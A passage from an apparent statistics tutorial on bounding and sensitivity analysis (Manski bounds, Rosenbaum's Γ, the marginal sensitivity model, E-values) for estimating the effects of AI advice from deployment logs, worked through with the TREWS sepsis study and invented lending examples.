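| At most as sick, and never causes a death | −4.5 to 0 |

Logged variables become useful once the analyst assumes a direction. If the assumption holds among patients with the same logged variables, the adjusted difference replaces the raw difference as the endpoint. With the published adjusted estimate of −3.34 points, the narrowest range in the table would become roughly −3.3 to 0.

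Another assumption about direction is that patients with higher risk scores in the log would on average do no better than patients with lower scores, whichever exposure they all received. Manski and Pepper call such a score a monotone instrumental variable. An ordinary instrument requires the averages to be equal. Suppose half the cases have low scores and half have high ones. The no-assumption bounds on the rate of bad outcomes without the exposure are 20% to 40% for low scores and 10% to 90% for high scores. Under the assumption, the high-score rate can't be below the low-score rate, so it must be at least 20%, and the lower limit for all cases rises from 15% to 20%.

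The gain may be small. Manski and Pepper first worked out the idea in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, where they used a test of ability in this way to bound the effect of schooling on wages. The score narrowed the range little by itself but gave fairly tight bounds together with monotone response and monotone selection.

### Which of these assumptions can TREWS support?

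The recorded signs of severity conflict, so they don't justify either direction. The smaller gap after adjustment is only a weak reason to lean towards "at most as sick", because in an adjusted analysis the assumption has to hold for the severity that remains hidden. An analyst who can't choose a direction has to allow both, and the two ranges together cover everything from −59.8 to +40.2.

Both directions could also be wrong. Clinicians may have quickly confirmed the patients whom treatment would help most, who had a high risk of death without prompt treatment and a low risk with it. Those patients would have a higher risk of death than the others in a hospital that confirmed nobody, but a lower risk in a hospital that confirmed everybody. Under that pattern, the range is −54.1 to +28.5.

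The assumption "never causes a death" is easier to defend here than for most AI advice, because the study included only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so the alert was right about all of them. But the fluids that doctors give for sepsis can overload a weak heart, and a doctor who has settled on sepsis may miss a second illness. The assumption would be much harder to defend across all alerts, because most of the commercial version's flags were false alarms, and clinicians who accepted every flag would often treat patients for an illness they didn't have.

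The assumption that the tool never harms must hold for every case, which is much stronger than a benefit on average. A tool could save lives overall in a trial and still kill some patients who would have lived without it. When advice can be wrong and people sometimes follow it, "never harms" is usually false for acceptance. It is often false for availability too, because staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in practice, and gave so many false alarms that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. A nurse who is reassured because there was no alert might call a doctor later than she would have without the tool.

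The assumption is most credible when the exposure only adds a check that can't worsen the outcome in question. The safety-net alert in the German breast-screening study prompts a radiologist to look again at an examination already judged clear. It is hard to see how that second look could cause a cancer to go undetected, though it could cause an unnecessary biopsy, which is a different outcome. Having the safety net available is a different exposure from receiving an alert, since radiologists who know it is there may read less carefully the first time.

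A log can occasionally refute these assumptions. If exposure never harms and the exposed cases were no more severe than the others, the exposed group can't have the higher rate of bad outcomes. A positive raw difference would therefore prove that at least one assumption is wrong, but a negative one doesn't show that both are right. At the invented company that gave its model the routine outages, 25% of the model's outages lasted more than a day, compared with 50% of the others. The exposed cases were less severe, and the combined assumptions give a range of −25 to 0 percentage points. The true effect was +5, so the assumption that exposure never harms was false, but the company couldn't have discovered this from its log.

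A weaker assumption is that the exposure harms at most a given share of cases. The average effect can't exceed that share. If confirmation caused the death of at most 1 patient in 100, and the confirmed patients were no sicker than the others, the effect would be between −4.5 and +1 percentage points. This range no longer settles the sign, but a hospital may find a 1% limit easier to discuss than a claim that harm never happens.

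### Sampling error and the width of the range

The limits are estimates, because another 6,877 patients would have given slightly different counts. Each no-assumption limit has a standard error of 0.59 points. Extending the range by the usual 1.96 standard errors at each end gives −61.0 to +41.4, an interval that should contain the whole range of possible effects in at least 95% of samples. Sampling error therefore adds a little over a point at each end of a range 100 points wide. With a hundred times as many patients, it would add about a tenth of a point at each end, but the range itself would still be 100 points wide.

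An analyst usually wants an interval that contains the true effect, and this interval can be slightly shorter than one that contains the whole range. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, start from the fact that the true effect can't be close to both ends of a wide range. If it is at the lower end, the interval will miss it only when the estimated lower limit is too high, so the whole 5% risk of error can go on that side. The same holds at the upper end. The multiplier then falls from 1.96 to 1.645, and the interval for TREWS is −60.8 to +41.2.

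Using 1.645 every time would cause trouble when the range is narrow, because the true effect is then close to both ends and the interval could miss on either side. Coverage could fall to 90%, and the interval could be shorter than the one for an effect that the data identify exactly. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier depend on the width. With L and U for the estimated limits, and se for a standard error, their interval runs from L − C × se(L) to U + C × se(U), where C solves:

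Φ( C + (U − L) / larger of the two standard errors ) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. C is 1.96 when the range has zero width, about 1.68 when it is one standard error wide, and 1.645 when it is wide.

Stoye (2008), in *More on confidence intervals for partially identified parameters*, found that the proof for the general case implicitly assumes that the estimate of the bounds' width is unusually precise when the width is close to zero. He also provides an interval that doesn't require this precision. The issue doesn't arise for no-assumption bounds on a yes-or-no outcome, because their width is exactly 1. It can matter when added assumptions leave narrow bounds whose width the analyst has to estimate.

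For the range of −4.5 to 0, the upper limit comes from an assumption, so it has no sampling error. The lower limit has a standard error of 0.94 points, so the 95% interval runs from −6.1 to 0. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

In small samples, estimated bounds that use a monotone instrumental variable tend to be too narrow. The formula takes the highest of several estimated lower limits and the lowest of several estimated upper limits, so it tends to select those that are too far inwards by chance. Manski and Pepper warn of this bias and describe a correction for it.

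### Outcomes without an upper limit

Filling in the missing outcomes with 0 and 1 gives valid bounds when the outcome cannot fall outside that range. Many outcomes in deployment logs, such as the cost of a claim or the length of a hospital stay, have no natural maximum, so analysts sometimes use the largest value in the sample. *Finite-Sample Nonparametric Bounds* (Lordan and Nobari, 2025) points out that the true averages often fall outside such limits when a few firms have extreme results, and proposes replacing the sample extremes with a confidence band for finite samples.

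Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, replace the limit on outcomes with a limit on how much two distributions can differ. The first is the distribution of outcomes among the exposed cases, which the log shows. The second is the distribution that would result if every case were exposed. If e is the share of similar cases that are exposed, those cases already make up that share of the second distribution, which limits how much it can differ from the first. Jung and Kang prove limits for several measures of the difference. The limit is 1 − e for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and −log e for Kullback–Leibler divergence.

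Besides overlap, the bounds require that any outcome possible under one distribution is also possible under the other, and that the outcome has a finite mean and variance. They don't require a figure for the strength of hidden confounding.

The method does not narrow the bounds for yes-or-no outcomes. In the TREWS data e is 0.614, so under the total-variation limit, mortality if everyone were confirmed could be anywhere from 0 to 53%. Filling in the missing outcomes gave 9.0% to 47.6%, which was already the narrowest range the data allow without further assumptions.

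The method also can't produce a finite upper limit for an outcome that has no maximum. Suppose 1% of the unexposed patients would, if exposed, have stayed in hospital for an enormous number of days. So few patients barely change the measured difference between the distributions, but they can raise the average stay without limit. For each of the five measures that Jung and Kang work out, their formula then gives an infinite upper limit. Software applied to real data will still return a finite number, because every sample has a largest value. An organisation is better off stating a maximum it can defend, or choosing a yes-or-no outcome such as "stayed more than 14 days".

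### Outcomes seen only after some decisions

So far, the log has recorded how every case ended. Often, though, a log records the outcome only if someone made a particular decision. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial only if a judge releases the defendant. This is called the selective labels problem, and it also affects the rejected safety-net alerts in the breast-screening study.

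Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and grants 600, of which 60 end in default. If it had granted all 1,000, between 60 and 460 would have ended in default, a rate between 6% and 46%. The width of this range, 40 percentage points, equals the share of applicants the bank refused.

The bounds on the effect of an AI model widen as well. Suppose loan officers see a model's advice on some applications, and the bad outcome is a wrong decision. A decision is wrong if it grants a loan to someone who defaults or refuses someone who would have repaid. For a granted loan, the log shows whether the decision was right, and only the decision under the other exposure is missing. For a refused application, neither potential outcome is known. The advice may have corrected a wrong decision or spoiled a right one, so the effect on that case can be anything from −1 to +1. The width for all cases is therefore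 1 plus the share with no recorded outcome. With 40% refused, it is 140 percentage points out of a possible 200.

Assumptions about direction are often more believable in lending than in the sepsis study, because officers refuse people who look risky. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lets the analyst assume a range for the difference in outcome rates between unselected and selected cases with the same logged variables. If refused applicants would default at a rate 0 to 20 percentage points above the 10% rate on granted loans, the default rate for all 1,000 applicants is between 10% and 18%, compared with between 6% and 46% without the assumption.

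The zero in that range is worth checking. Rambachan and colleagues note that a loan also depends on whether the applicant accepts the terms. Some applicants who decline may be very low-risk and have a better offer elsewhere. If there are many of them, the applicants without a loan might be safer than the borrowers.

The limits can come from other records, such as defaults on the same people's other debts. Rambachan and colleagues applied the approach to personal loans at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored hidden confounding, the bank's credit score appeared more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. The researchers calculated how much confounding would make that difference disappear.

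*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives bounds for the case where a judge or other decision-maker saw information that the log does not record. It obtains a single value instead of a range only by assuming overlap and assuming that, among cases with the same logged variables, the missing outcomes are like the observed ones. The second assumption again rules out hidden severity.

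### Comparing two decision policies

An organisation may want to know whether its model alone would decide better than its staff do now. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) directly bounds the difference in accuracy between the two policies. Bounding each policy's accuracy separately and then subtracting would count some of the uncertainty twice.

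Suppose the same bank runs a model on its 1,000 applications and finds that the model would also grant 600 loans, but to a slightly different group of applicants.

| | Model would grant | Model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officers granted | 500 applicants, 465 repaid | 100 applicants, 75 repaid |
| Officers refused | 100 applicants, repayment unknown | 300 applicants, repayment unknown |

The officers were right about the 540 borrowers who repaid and about any of the 400 people they refused who would have defaulted, so their accuracy is between 54% and 94%. Among the people the officers lent to, the model would be right to grant 465 loans and refuse 25. It could be right about anywhere from none to all of the 400 people the officers refused, so its accuracy is between 49% and 89%. Subtracting the officers' range from the model's puts the model anywhere from 45 percentage points worse to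 35 points better.

But the extremes of that range are impossible, because they require the 300 people whom both policies refuse to be defaulters when the analyst scores one policy and good borrowers when the analyst scores the other. Both policies are right or wrong about those 300 together, so only the people they disagree about affect the difference. Among the 100 people whom only the officers accepted, the officers were right 75 times and the model 25 times, which puts the model 50 correct decisions behind. Among the 100 whom only the model would accept, the model could be anywhere from 100 behind to 100 ahead. The total difference is therefore between −150 and +50 decisions, or −15 and +5 points, which reduces the width of the range from 80 points to 20.

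The model would newly accept 100 applicants, and the comparison now depends only on how many of them would repay. The model is more accurate than the officers only if more than 75 would. The bank could find out by lending to some of them.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, for accuracy, the gain is at least twice the uncertainty about the cases that neither policy selects. Here that uncertainty is 30 points, so the gain is at least 60. There is no gain for a measure that ignores those cases, such as the share of granted loans that are repaid. Their method also requires the analyst to work out what the new policy would have decided in every logged case. This is possible for a model that uses only logged variables, but not for staff assisted by a new model, because their decisions would depend on things the log doesn't contain. The method therefore can't replace a study of how people use the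 advice.

Guerdan and colleagues tried the method on about 48,000 patient records from a synthetic version of a real data set. Doctors had considered these patients for a care programme for people at high risk. The existing policy combined an algorithm's risk score with the doctors' judgement, and the alternative used the algorithm alone. They compared the policies' negative predictive value, which is the share of excluded patients who were rightly excluded. Bounding the difference directly showed that the algorithm alone would do worse for the population as a whole and for three of the four groups defined by race and age, all but White patients under 65. Subtracting separate bounds for each policy showed which was better only for patients aged 65 and over, not for the population as a whole. Because the data are synthetic, they don't present this as a verdict on the real programme.

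Cancelling the shared cases did not settle the sign, because the range tends to remain uninformative without further assumptions. So Guerdan and colleagues also used the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how strongly the doctors' unrecorded information could have affected whom they enrolled.

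## Measuring sensitivity to hidden severity

A sensitivity analysis falls between no-assumption bounds, which place no limit on hidden severity, and an adjusted estimate, which assumes there is none. The analyst limits how strongly hidden severity can be related to the exposure, finds the range of effects possible under that limit, and relaxes the limit until the range includes zero. The smallest limit that gives a range including zero is called the breakdown value. It measures how much hidden severity the finding could withstand, but not how much there is.

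### Matched pairs and Γ

In 1987 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed a sensitivity analysis for studies that match exposed cases with similar unexposed ones. Suppose a hospital pairs each sepsis patient whose alert a clinician promptly confirmed with an unconfirmed patient whose logged variables are the same. If no severity is hidden, either patient was equally likely to be the confirmed one, as if someone had tossed a coin. Rosenbaum's model lets the coin be biased, up to a limit. The odds of confirmation (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) may differ between the two patients by a factor of at most Γ. If π₁ and π₂ are their probabilities of confirmation:

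1/Γ ≤ [π₁/(1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ≤ Γ

Each pair contains one confirmed patient. Either it is the first patient, which has probability π₁(1 − π₂), or it is the second, which has probability π₂(1 − π₁). The chance that it is the first is therefore:

π₁(1 − π₂) / [π₁(1 − π₂) + π₂(1 − π₁)]

Dividing top and bottom by π₂(1 − π₁) turns this into r/(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the two patients' odds. Since r is at most Γ, the chance is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). This bound is 50% when Γ is 1, 60% when it is 1.5 and 67% when it is 2.

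The test starts from the hypothesis that confirmation did not affect whether any patient died, so the only thing left to chance is which patient in each pair the clinicians confirmed. Pairs in which both patients died or both survived are uninformative because they would look the same whichever patient was confirmed. The test therefore uses only discordant pairs, where exactly one patient died. In the worst case, the survivor's odds of confirmation were Γ times the other patient's in every discordant pair, so the probability that the survivor was the confirmed patient is Γ/(1 + Γ).

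The TREWS study did not publish matched pairs, so the numbers here are invented. In the 200 discordant pairs, where exactly one patient died, the unconfirmed patient died in 120 and the confirmed patient in 80. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this favourable to confirmation if confirmation had no effect. It is calculated from the normal approximation with a continuity correction.

| Γ | Highest chance that the survivor is the confirmed patient | Expected number of such pairs out of 200 | Largest one-sided p-value |
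|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 100.0 | 0.003 |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 104.8 | 0.018 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 109.1 | 0.070 |

The largest p-value rises above the conventional 0.05 threshold near Γ = 1.17. Heng and Small (2020) call this point the "sensitivity value" in *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions*. Chance and hidden severity together are an unlikely explanation for the result when Γ is below this value, but could explain it when Γ is higher.

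Rejecting the hypothesis means only that confirmation changed the outcome for at least one patient. Confirmation may have saved some patients and killed others. The test also doesn't measure the size of the effect, because it ignores pairs in which both patients had the same outcome. The p-value is the same whether the 200 discordant pairs came from 250 pairs in total, in which case mortality was 16 percentage points lower among the confirmed patients, or from 20,000, in which case it was 0.2 points lower.

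A low sensitivity value can also reflect a small study. With 2,000 discordant pairs split in the same proportion, the value would rise from 1.17 to about 1.39. More pairs could never raise it above 1.5, the ratio of 120 to 80, because hidden severity alone would then produce the observed split.

Using one Γ for every pair can make a result look more fragile than it is. Suppose a clinician at the bedside answered the alert in half of the 200 pairs, and someone who saw only the chart answered it remotely in the other half. A patient's appearance can influence only the bedside decisions. With Γ at 1.2 for the bedside pairs and 1 for the remote pairs, the largest p-value is 0.017, compared with 0.070 when Γ is 1.2 for all pairs.

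Heng and Small prove that this looseness is almost inevitable whenever a logged variable changes how strongly the hidden factor affects exposure. Their correction adds a second number, λ, which is the hidden factor's effect on the log odds of exposure at the variable's highest value divided by its effect at the lowest. When λ is between −1 and 1, the limit for a pair is Γ to the power |(λ − 1)x + 1|, where x is the logged variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The remote pairs have x = 1 and λ = 0, so their limit is Γ⁰ = 1. The analyst has to justify λ as well as Γ, which is easy here but may not be elsewhere.

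### Translating Γ into a hidden factor

Γ limits only the link between hidden severity and exposure. The worst case also assumes that the hidden factor almost perfectly predicts who dies, which few real factors do. Rosenbaum and Jeffrey Silber therefore introduced amplification, which translates Γ into two numbers, one for the factor's link with exposure and one for its link with the outcome.

Suppose one patient in each discordant pair has a weak heart that the log doesn't record. Let a be the odds that this is the unconfirmed patient, and b the odds that this is the patient who died. These are the factor's odds ratios with exposure and outcome. If confirmation has no effect, the two events are independent within the pair. The unconfirmed patient is then the one who died if the patient with the weak heart was both unconfirmed and the one who died, or was neither. The chance of this is:

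[a/(1 + a)] × [b/(1 + b)] + [1/(1 + a)] × [1/(1 + b)] = (ab + 1) / [(1 + a)(1 + b)]

The chance of the opposite result is (a + b) / [(1 + a)(1 + b)]. Dividing one by the other gives the odds, which play the part of Γ:

Γ = (ab + 1)/(a + b)

In the invented example, the sensitivity value of 1.17 corresponds to a hidden factor with odds ratios of about 1.8 for both exposure and death, or to one with 1.5 for exposure and 2.3 for death. A factor that doubles both odds gives Γ = 1.25, which is more than enough to overturn the finding. As the odds ratio for death, b, grows without limit, Γ approaches the odds ratio for exposure, a. This is the worst case, in which the hidden factor determines who dies.

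A doctor can compare an odds ratio of 2 for death with known risk factors, but would struggle to do the same with Γ = 1.25. Amplification doesn't change the p-values or make the finding more robust.

### The marginal sensitivity model and Λ

Many analyses of deployment logs use weighting rather than matching. If clinicians promptly confirm 80% of patients with a given set of logged values, the analysis counts each confirmed patient as 1.25 patients, with the extra 0.25 representing the unconfirmed ones. The weights are correct only if the log includes everything that affects both confirmation and death.

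The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, allows those weights to be wrong by a limited amount. It compares a patient's true odds of exposure, given the logged variables and everything hidden, with the odds estimated from the logged variables alone:

1/Λ ≤ (true odds of exposure) ÷ (odds estimated from logged variables) ≤ Λ

The crude TREWS counts include no logged variables to adjust for, so every patient has the same estimated odds of prompt confirmation, 4,220/2,657 or 1.59, which is a probability of 61%. When Λ is 1.2, a patient's true odds can be anywhere from 1.32 to 1.91, which is a probability between 57% and 66%.

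By Bayes' rule, any hidden kind of patient's share of the unconfirmed group divided by its share of the confirmed group equals the overall odds of confirmation divided by that kind's own odds. So Λ also limits how much more common any kind of patient can be in one group than in the other, and this limits the effect. One such kind is patients who would die even with prompt confirmation. They make up 14.6% of the confirmed group, the share who died, so they must make up between 14.6%/Λ and 14.6% × Λ of the unconfirmed group. Similarly, because 19.2% of the unconfirmed patients died, between 19.2%/Λ and 19.2% × Λ of the confirmed patients would have died without prompt confirmation.

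At Λ = 1.2, if clinicians had promptly confirmed everyone, at most 17.5% of the 2,657 unconfirmed patients would have died. Adding these 466.2 expected deaths to the 617 among the confirmed patients gives a total of at most 1,083.2. If clinicians had promptly confirmed nobody, at least 16.0% of the 4,220 confirmed patients would have died. Adding these 673.7 expected deaths to the 509 among the unconfirmed patients gives a total of at least 1,182.7. Promptly confirming everyone rather than nobody would therefore have prevented at least 99.5 expected deaths among the 6,877 patients, a change in mortality of −1.4 percentage points.

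With e for the share exposed, and p₁ and p₀ for the rates of bad outcomes among the exposed and unexposed, the limits are:

lower limit = [e + (1 − e)/Λ] × (p₁ − Λp₀)

upper limit = [e + (1 − e)Λ] × (p₁ − p₀/Λ)

| Λ | Effect of confirmation on deaths, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 |
| 1.2 | −7.8 to −1.4 |
| 1.31 | −9.5 to 0 |
| 1.5 | −12.3 to +2.2 |
| 2 | −19.1 to +7.0 |

The upper limit combines the worst case for patients with confirmation and the best case for patients without it. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, prove that both can be true at once, so the limits are sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same data and the same Λ. They call this surprising because it isn't expected to hold in general for Rosenbaum's model.

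### Why the breakdown value is 1.31

The upper limit is zero when p₁ equals p₀/Λ, so the breakdown value of Λ is p₀/p₁, the unconfirmed patients' death rate divided by the confirmed patients' death rate. For TREWS this is 19.16%/14.62%, or 1.31. At that value, the unconfirmed patients could have died at their observed rate of 19.2% even with prompt confirmation (1.31 × 14.62%), and the confirmed patients could have died at their observed rate of 14.6% without it (19.16%/1.31). Confirmation would then have changed neither group's mortality, and the whole gap would come from differences between the patients.

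The finding could fail with less hidden information than one might expect. Overall, patients had a 61% chance of prompt confirmation. It would be enough for facts missing from the log to move that chance to 55% for some patients and 68% for others, if those facts were also closely enough related to death.

The share of patients exposed doesn't affect the breakdown value, but when bad outcomes are common, the value comes from a different ratio. Λ limits how much more common deaths can be in one group than in the other, and it limits survivors in the same way. When the two groups' rates of bad outcomes add up to more than 100%, the limit on good outcomes determines the breakdown value. If 60% of exposed cases and 70% of unexposed cases end badly, the ratio of bad outcomes is 70%/60%, or 1.17, but the ratio of good outcomes is 40%/30%, so the breakdown value is 1.33. In general, the breakdown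 value is the greater of the two ratios, each calculated with the larger rate on top.

The figure of 1.31 is also too favorable to TREWS, because it comes from the crude counts. Adjusting for logged variables reduced the relative benefit to 18.7%, which gives a breakdown value of about 1/0.813, or 1.23, if the relative benefit was the same for all kinds of patients and none of them had very high mortality. The lower end of the 95% interval for the relative benefit (9.4% to 27.0%) gives a breakdown value of only 1.10.

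### Logged variables, quantiles and resampling

When the analysis adjusts for logged variables, Λ limits only the influence that hidden severity still has among similar cases. The analyst calculates bounds on the effect for each kind of case, then averages them. Better logs can make the analysis more robust by leaving less severity hidden and by predicting the outcome more accurately.

Dorn and Guo give a formula for the second benefit when the outcome follows a normal distribution among similar cases. The range extends on either side of the adjusted estimate by:

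[(Λ² − 1)/Λ] × φ(Φ⁻¹(Λ/(Λ + 1))) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of outcomes among similar cases, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on that curve. At Λ = 2, the range extends 0.55σ each way. Suppose a model appears to shorten hospital stays by 1.5 days. If stays of similar patients have a standard deviation of 4 days, the effect is between −3.7 and +0.7 days, so the model could be shortening or lengthening stays. If a log with more detail about each patient reduces the standard deviation to 2 days, the range is −2.6 to −0.4 days.

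Better prediction narrows the range less for yes-or-no outcomes. If every kind of case has a risk below 1/(1 + Λ), the highest risk the unexposed cases could have had if exposed is Λ times the observed risk, and averaging over kinds of cases gives the same result as pooling them. Better prediction narrows the range only when some kinds of cases fall above that threshold and others below it. For example, when Λ = 1.5, the threshold is 40%. If half the cases have a 5% risk and half a 65% risk, in equal proportions among the exposed and unexposed, the pooled risk is 35% and the highest possible risk is 52.5%. Calculating the highest possible risk separately for each kind gives 7.5% and 76.7%, which average 42.1%.

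For outcomes such as cost or length of stay, the worst case gives extra weight to the highest values. For length of stay at Λ = 2, the third of patients with the longest stays get a weight of 2 and the rest get ½, so the average weight is still 1. In general, the cut-off is the quantile at level Λ/(Λ + 1), the value below which that share of outcomes falls. It must be set separately for each kind of patient, because the longest third of stays begins at a different length after a hip operation than after a stroke.

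The earlier method in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) allows weights that contradict the log. It lets each patient's weight vary freely between its limits, then divides by the total. In the TREWS data at Λ = 1.2, this permits weights under which the confirmed patients stand in for only 2,357 unconfirmed patients, although the log contains 2,657. Applied to the crude counts, the method gives a range of −9.9 to +0.5 percentage points instead of −7.8 to −1.4. An analyst who used it would conclude that the sign of the effect was in doubt at Λ = 1.2, although the data and the model together imply a negative effect.

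The quantile-balancing method of Dorn and Guo removes the excess by also requiring that the weighted cases reproduce the average of the estimated quantile in the full data. In large samples, badly estimated quantiles make the range too wide rather than too narrow. Their estimation guarantees assume a continuous outcome, so an analyst with a yes-or-no outcome should use the formulas above for each kind of case.

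Zhao and colleagues use a bootstrap to account for sampling error, because working out a standard error for every possible pattern of hidden severity is impractical. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the logged cases, with replacement, then re-estimates the odds of exposure and recalculates both limits. After many repetitions, the 2.5th percentile of the lower limits and the 97.5th percentile of the upper limits form an interval that contains the whole range of possible effects in at least 95% of large samples. After allowing for sampling error, the crude TREWS interval reaches zero at a Λ of about 1.18, compared with 1.31 before.

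The intervals can fall short of this guarantee in small samples. In one set of simulations by Dorn and Guo, with 500 cases each, nominal 90% intervals covered the whole range about 85% of the time when the quantiles were estimated by linear regression, even though the linear model was correct. The earlier method's wider intervals always covered it in those simulations. Zhao and colleagues point out that if an analyst estimates the odds of exposure with a logistic regression that doesn't fit, Λ has to allow for that error as well as for hidden severity.

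*Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) extends the sensitivity model to exposures that are repeated or vary in amount, such as a series of recommendations or the number of minutes a person spends with an AI model. It also lets the analyst tighten the limit Λ for cases where hidden confounding is known to be weaker. For a single yes-or-no exposure, its bounds match the sharp ones. The paper uses Γ for the parameter that most of the literature calls Λ, so readers comparing published values need to check how the parameter is defined.

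### How Γ and Λ are related

Γ compares two similar cases, while Λ compares one case with the average for similar cases. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) describes Γ as limiting the diameter of a set and Λ as limiting its radius.

Suppose that among patients with identical charts, half look unwell and have a 60% chance of prompt confirmation, and half look well and have a 40% chance. Their odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and the odds at the average chance of 50% are 1. The smallest Λ that allows this is 1.5, but the smallest Γ is 1.5/0.67, or 2.25. If only one patient in 100 has a 60% chance and the others have 50%, the smallest Λ and Γ are both about 1.5, because the average is close to 50%. In general, the smallest Γ lies between the smallest Λ and its square. A breakdown value of Λ = 1.31 therefore corresponds to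 a Γ between 1.31 and 1.72, depending on how common the hidden factor is.

This matters when an analyst has a particular factor in mind. If half of all similar patients receive prompt confirmation, a factor present in 90% of them can't double the odds relative to the average. Doubling the odds would give those patients a two-thirds chance of prompt confirmation, so they alone would make up 60% of all similar patients, more than the half who receive it. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that Rosenbaum's model is compatible with any assumed distribution of the hidden factor, while the marginal model is not. Γ is thus safer for a named factor whose frequency is roughly known, while Λ is more convenient for an average effect when the analyst can't say what is hidden.

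Both parameters limit the most extreme case. If staff always confirm the alert for a patient who has collapsed, and the log doesn't record the collapse, that patient's true odds of confirmation are infinite and no finite Γ or Λ is correct, however rare such patients are. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention newer models that limit an average departure instead. These models give narrower ranges but are arguably harder to interpret.

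### Limiting outcomes instead of decisions

Choosing Γ or Λ requires a view on how hidden facts influenced past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues argue that this view is hard to form when judges, doctors or managers made the decisions, and harder still when several people made them. Limiting the difference in outcomes, as in the earlier bank example, avoids the need for that view. The limit can also be a ratio. For example, an analyst could assume that applicants without loans would default at between 1 and 1.5 times the rate of similar borrowers.

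The two approaches are closely connected. In the TREWS calculation, a limit of Λ on the odds of confirmation implied that, if clinicians had promptly confirmed everybody, the unconfirmed patients would have died at between 1/Λ and Λ times the rate of the confirmed ones. Rambachan and colleagues show that Rosenbaum's model also implies limits on outcomes. So a hospital can present the breakdown value of 1.31 to its doctors by asking whether the unconfirmed patients would still have had 31% higher mortality with the same prompt response. A doctor may be able to answer that without guessing why colleagues confirmed an alert.

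Limits on outcomes can also be lopsided, which suits an analyst who suspects which group would have had higher mortality but isn't certain. Suppose that under either policy, the unconfirmed patients would have had between 0.9 and 1.2 times the mortality of the confirmed ones. The effect then lies between −6.4 and −1.4 percentage points. At Λ = 1.2, the upper end is the same but the lower end is −7.8.

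The Australian lending study by Rambachan and colleagues used this approach on 372,346 personal loan applications made between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Among borrowers, the credit score's mean squared error was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes than for the others. The researchers assumed that applicants without a loan were at least as likely to default as similar borrowers. They then raised the upper limit on these applicants' default rate, starting from the rate for similar borrowers, until the two income groups' ranges for the error overlapped. This happened at 1.69 times the borrowers' rate. If similar borrowers default at a rate of 2%, that limit is about 3.4%.

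At a multiplier of 1.69, the ranges touch and the gap could disappear, but only if hidden risk raises the error for higher-income applicants as much as the limit allows while keeping the error for lower-income applicants as small as possible. If hidden risk affected both groups in the same way, the gap could remain at a larger multiplier.

A breakdown value also applies to one claim, not to a whole data set. On a different measure of accuracy, how well the score ranks applicants by risk, the income groups hardly differed to begin with (0.603 for higher incomes and 0.616 for lower ones, where 0.5 is chance), and their ranges already overlapped almost completely at a multiplier of 1.25. An organisation that reports a breakdown value therefore needs to state the measure and comparison it refers to.

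### The E-value

The most widely reported breakdown value in medicine can be calculated from a published relative risk alone. It grew out of the debate over smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered the suggestion that a hidden factor, such as a genetic predisposition, caused both. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking had no effect, the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain this, and nobody had found such a factor.

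Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding built on this reasoning in 2017 with the E-value, according to *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026). The E-value is the smallest strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both the exposure and the outcome to account for the whole association between them.

The formula follows from a short calculation. Suppose confirmation has no effect, and a hidden factor multiplies the risk of death by r. Let q be the share of unconfirmed patients who have the factor, and suppose that it is s times as common among them as among the confirmed patients. The ratio of the groups' death rates is then:

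[1 + (r − 1)q] / [1 + (r − 1)q/s]

This ratio is largest when every unconfirmed patient has the factor (q = 1), and it then equals rs/(r + s − 1). Let R be the observed ratio, with the higher risk on top. Setting r and s to the same value E gives E² = R(2E − 1), which has the solution:

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

For TREWS, the adjusted reduction of 18.7% is a relative risk of 0.813. A relative risk below 1 has to be inverted first, so R is 1.23 and the E-value is 1.76. A hidden factor could therefore explain the adjusted estimate if it were 1.76 times as common among unconfirmed patients and multiplied the risk of death by 1.76. The end of the 95% interval closest to no effect is a relative risk of 0.906, which gives an E-value of 1.44, so a factor with both ratios at 1.44 could extend the interval to no effect. The formula printed in Xiang and colleagues' paper omits the inversion and would give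 1.20 for TREWS, although the E-values in their table are correct.

The adjusted finding has a breakdown value of 1.23 and an E-value of 1.76, both calculated from the same ratio. Λ limits only the hidden factor's link with exposure and allows its link with death to be as strong as necessary, as in Cornfield's argument. The E-value limits both links, so it is always larger than the breakdown value, and the larger number doesn't mean the finding is more robust. For the crude counts, converting the breakdown value of 1.31 gives an E-value of 1.95.

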